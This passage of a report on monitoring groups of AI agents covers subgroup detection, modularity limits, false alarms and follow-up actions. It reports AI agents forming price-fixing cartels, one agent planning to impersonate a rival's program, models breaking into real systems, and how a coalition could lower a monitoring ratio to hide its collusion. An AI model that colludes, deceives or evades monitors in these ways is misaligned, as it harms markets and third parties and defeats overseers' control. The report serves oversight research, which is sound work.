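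Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 business simulations, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many messages, and Andon Labs suggests that it may have colluded more because it interacted more. Reporting both the cartels per run and the number of messages would let readers consider this explanation.

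The report should give the order within subgroups and the order between them, not just the ratio of the two, because the ratio can be near 1 both when the group is united and when the agents are unconnected. The comparison can also use approval instead of direction, much as Community Notes looks for support from people who usually disagree.

**Membership.** Price and colleagues describe Moltbook's communities with five standard measures: the number of communities, their sizes, the number of links between them, and two measures of how sharply the network divides. A report could include all five without naming any members, so it must list the members separately.

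A single score for the list's stability can also mislead. One common score is the share of agent pairs that are either together in both lists or separated in both. Suppose the five dissenters in the 95-to-5 group rejoin the majority and five other agents take their place. The two lists still match on 4,050 of the 4,950 pairs, or 82 percent, although they have no dissenters in common. The report should therefore name the agents that moved.

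The report should have a separate entry for the smallest subgroup that describes what its members are doing, because a small subgroup barely affects an average. This entry should also cover agents that fit into no subgroup.

**Influence.** This entry should show which agents assigned work to others, what share of the assignments came from the most active assigners, and how far the assignments spread. It should identify agents by login records kept outside their control. In Anthropic's conflict over programming languages, one agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as a rival's TypeScript program so that the rival would leave it alone.

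A monitoring report should track changes over time, at intervals that suit how quickly the group changes. On Moltbook, the median time between an account's first and last observed action was 2.48 minutes, so a weekly membership list would consist mostly of accounts that had already stopped acting. Most of the conflicts between newer Claude models ended within two hours, so a daily snapshot could miss one. The report should also give separate figures for each period, because combined data can make a temporary leader look permanent.

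The report should list the channels that were not observed, including any shared place where agents can leave a trace. Anthropic had three to eight agents set prices in a simulated market. Given a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

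Missing data can change a monitoring report's findings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including the logs of helper agents, and found no others as serious.

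Gaps in the data can also be concentrated where they matter most. The Moltbook data that Price and colleagues collected had at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments, so the busiest discussions were missing the most. A monitoring report should therefore not treat a lack of observed problems as evidence that there are none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about its alignment tests in a note added six days after publication, which warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

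### Applying the report to the three groups

All three of the 100-agent groups introduced at the start have r = 0.90. The nematic order parameter, r₂, which doubles every angle before averaging, clearly separates only one of them from the others:

r₂ = | (1/N) Σ e^(2iθ) |

In the scattered group, doubling every heading also doubles the spread. Since r = e^(−σ²/2), r₂ is e^(−(2σ)²/2), which equals r⁴, or 0.66.

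In the split group, each half moves at 25.8 degrees to the average direction. Doubling the angle gives 51.7 degrees, so r₂ = cos 51.7° = 0.62.

In the 95-to-5 group, north and south count as the same direction, so r₂ is 1.00.

The value of 1.00 reveals the reversed minority because it means that all the agents are moving along a single line. On a single line, r must equal the majority's share minus the minority's, so an r of 0.90 puts the minority at 5 percent of the group. The calculation doesn't identify which five agents are reversed.

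Values near 0.62 or 0.66 are much harder to interpret. Headings spread evenly across a 90-degree fan would also give an r of 0.90, with an r₂ of 0.64, even though the fan contains no factions. Multiplying the headings by seven would separate the two groups, giving 1.00 for the split group and nearly 0 for the scattered one. But this works only because seven times 52 degrees is close to a full circle, so an analyst would have to know the angle between the factions in advance.

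A histogram does not require that knowledge. With bars ten degrees wide, the split group has two bars of 50 agents and nothing between them. The scattered group has about 15 agents in the middle bar and gradually fewer on either side. The table also gives the results of dividing each group in two.

| Measure | Scattered | Split | 95-to-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global order, r | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
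| Order of doubled angles, r₂ | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Size of the two sides | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 95 and 5 |
| Order within each side | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Angle between the sides | 42° | 52° | 180° |
| Would one bell curve give the same result? | Yes | No | No |

The last row is the null-model comparison, which shows that the scattered group's two sides are just the left and right halves of a single spread. Checking whether each side keeps the same members might not have revealed this. If the agents' compass errors change at every reading, close to half the agents will switch sides between readings. But if each compass has a fixed error, the same agents will always be on the same side, and the membership list will be stable even though there are no factions.

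All these figures come from a single set of headings, so the report's entries on influence and change would need further records, such as message logs.

### When a list of subgroups is wrong

Many algorithms return subgroups where none exist, and their results also depend on the analyst's choices. Price and colleagues found 99 communities on Moltbook after leaving out the largest forums, but only five among the 100 best-connected agents. Both results are correct, but they describe different networks, so a report has to specify which agents and links it included.

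Price and colleagues used a common method that looks for the division with the highest *modularity*:

Q = Σ [ L_c / L − γ (d_c / 2L)² ]

The sum covers every community. L is the number of links in the network, L_c is the number inside community c, and d_c is the total number of link ends its members have. The second part of the formula is the share of links that would fall inside the community by chance. The setting γ is usually 1, and higher values favour smaller communities.

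Modularity can miss small subgroups in a large network, a problem known as the *resolution limit*. For example, it can miss cliques of five agents, all linked to one another, when single links join many such cliques in a ring.

| Network | Q, each clique separate | Q, neighbouring cliques merged in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cliques (100 agents) | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| 30 cliques (150 agents) | 0.876 | 0.888 |

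With 20 cliques, the method finds them correctly. With 30, it merges them in pairs, although nothing inside any clique has changed. Raising γ to 2 separates the 30 cliques again, but may also break up larger subgroups that are real. An operator worried about five colluding agents in a large collective should therefore try several values of γ and report how the list of subgroups changes.

Sometimes no method can find the subgroups, because the links contain too little information. Suppose a large network has two equal subgroups and otherwise random links, and each agent has an average of *a* links inside its own subgroup and *b* to the other. Mathematicians have proved that an algorithm can do better than guessing only if:

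(a − b)² > a + b

The *detectability threshold* is how much more agents must link within their subgroups than outside them before an algorithm can recover the subgroups from the links alone. If agents average nine links each, more than six must be inside their own subgroup and fewer than three outside it. At 5.5 inside and 3.5 outside, the subgroups exist, but no algorithm can recover them from the links alone. With more data, a smaller difference is enough, such as 56 links inside and 44 outside when agents average 100 each. These exact figures apply only to a simple kind of network, but they show why "no subgroups found" is weak reassurance when agents have exchanged few messages.

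A partition also misrepresents agents that belong to several subgroups, as many on Moltbook did. Some methods allow multiple memberships, but the subgroups they list are harder to compare from one period to the next. A simpler option is to keep the partition and add a list of agents with strong ties to more than one subgroup. These agents also deserve attention because they may carry ideas or instructions between subgroups.

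### What the extra detail costs

Testing every pair of agents produces many false findings. A group of 100 has 4,950 pairs, so a test with a 5 percent error rate would flag about 248 of them even if no agents were connected. Dividing the error rate by the number of pairs fixes this, but each pair then has to reach a significance level of about 0.00001. A shuffling test would need around 100,000 shuffles to measure a p-value that small, and researchers often use only 1,000. It takes less computation to test first whether the group's best division is stronger than the best division of shuffled data, or some other single statement about the whole group, and to examine individual pairs only if that test is positive.

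Hidden states are also hard to collect, and outsiders usually cannot get them. A company can monitor its own models with the spectral method that Berg and colleagues used on hidden states, but the method is much harder to apply to a marketplace where agents from several companies meet. Messages and actions are easier to obtain, although agents can control what they write. A report should state which kind of data it is based on.

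Membership lists raise privacy problems when agents work for people. Publishing ownership records, such as those for the Nano accounts on Moltbook, could reveal an owner's business partners or political contacts. A sensible compromise would be to publish subgroup sizes and behaviour, give members code names, and let only an auditor see who owns each agent. Code names offer limited protection for a subgroup of two or three, because its behaviour alone may identify it.

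Agents may also learn to defeat a measure. Anderson warns that if a harmful behaviour earns agents a high reward, adding an AI grader that penalises it puts pressure on them to do it more subtly or to collude in hiding it. A coalition could easily lower the within/across ratio, R. Suppose dependence is 1.0 bit inside the coalition and 0.1 bits across its boundary, so R is 10. If members copy enough harmless choices from outsiders to raise the dependence across the boundary to 0.5 bits, R falls to 2, even though the dependence inside the coalition is still 1.0 bit.

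Developers can reduce this risk by not training agents on the monitoring measures and by keeping some measures secret. Outsiders can't check a secret method, but developers could partly solve this by giving the details to an independent auditor. Developers could also plant small coalitions in a test copy of the group and report how many the monitor finds, which would give readers some idea of how many real ones it misses.

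### Why one number should still trigger the alarm

A single headline number is still useful for alarms because it is quick to calculate and operators can learn from experience how often it gives a false alarm. Adding more alarms increases the number of false ones. If each measure gives a false alarm on 1 percent of days, an operator using one measure will see a false alarm about every 100 days. With ten independent measures, there will be at least one on 9.6 percent of days, or about one day in ten. Operators who often check an alarm and find nothing wrong may stop looking carefully.

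Each measure in the report has to suit the danger it is meant to detect. A low ΔZ would have been a poor sign of consensus in the clock panels. For the 30 drones, the smallest distance between any two was a more useful safety alarm than average alignment would have been. For AI agents with access to outside systems, a count of unauthorised actions is probably a better alarm than average task success, because a single serious action can matter even if every other agent behaves well.

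Such an alarm misses changes that leave the number the same, so an operator should produce the other items in the report even when the alarm has not gone off. The operator could do this on a regular schedule, and also at random times so that agents cannot predict every closer check.

### Matching the follow-up to the finding

| Finding | Follow-up |
|---|---|
| The aggregate score falls, but no subgroup stands out from the null model | Check what all the agents share, such as sensors, instructions or data |
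| There are two large, stable factions | Compare their instructions and owners, and ask a person to settle any conflict |
| A small minority persists | Read its members' records before restricting them |
| Agents make the same mistakes without any sign of contact | Find the inputs that cause the mistakes, and add different models |
| Agents in a subgroup depend strongly on one another | Change one agent's behaviour in a test copy and see whether the others respond |
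| A few agents direct many others | Trace the results of their assignments, and test how the group works without them |
| Membership changes while the score stays the same | Look for changes in tasks, messages or software at that time |
| Some channels or agents were not observed | Extend the logging before relying on a reassuring result |

The wrong follow-up can waste effort or do harm. Replacing half the copies of a model with another model might reduce shared mistakes, but it will not resolve a conflict between agents given contradictory orders.

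Automatically removing a minority of agents is especially risky because the minority may be right. In Anthropic's tests that divided information among agents, an agent with a decisive fact had to persuade teammates who were inclined to agree on the wrong answer. In the Hugging Face incident, the few agents that refused on ethical grounds to take part were behaving better than the majority. A system that treated unusual agents as faulty could have shut down the objectors and left the attackers running.

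The strength of evidence an operator needs before acting depends on how much harm the action would do if the suspicion were wrong. If agents may be attacking an outside system, the operator should pause them and preserve their records without waiting for a null-model comparison. A statistical link between agents is enough to justify reading their messages. Accusing their owners of collusion requires much stronger evidence, such as messages that show an agreement or a test in which changing one agent changes what the others do.
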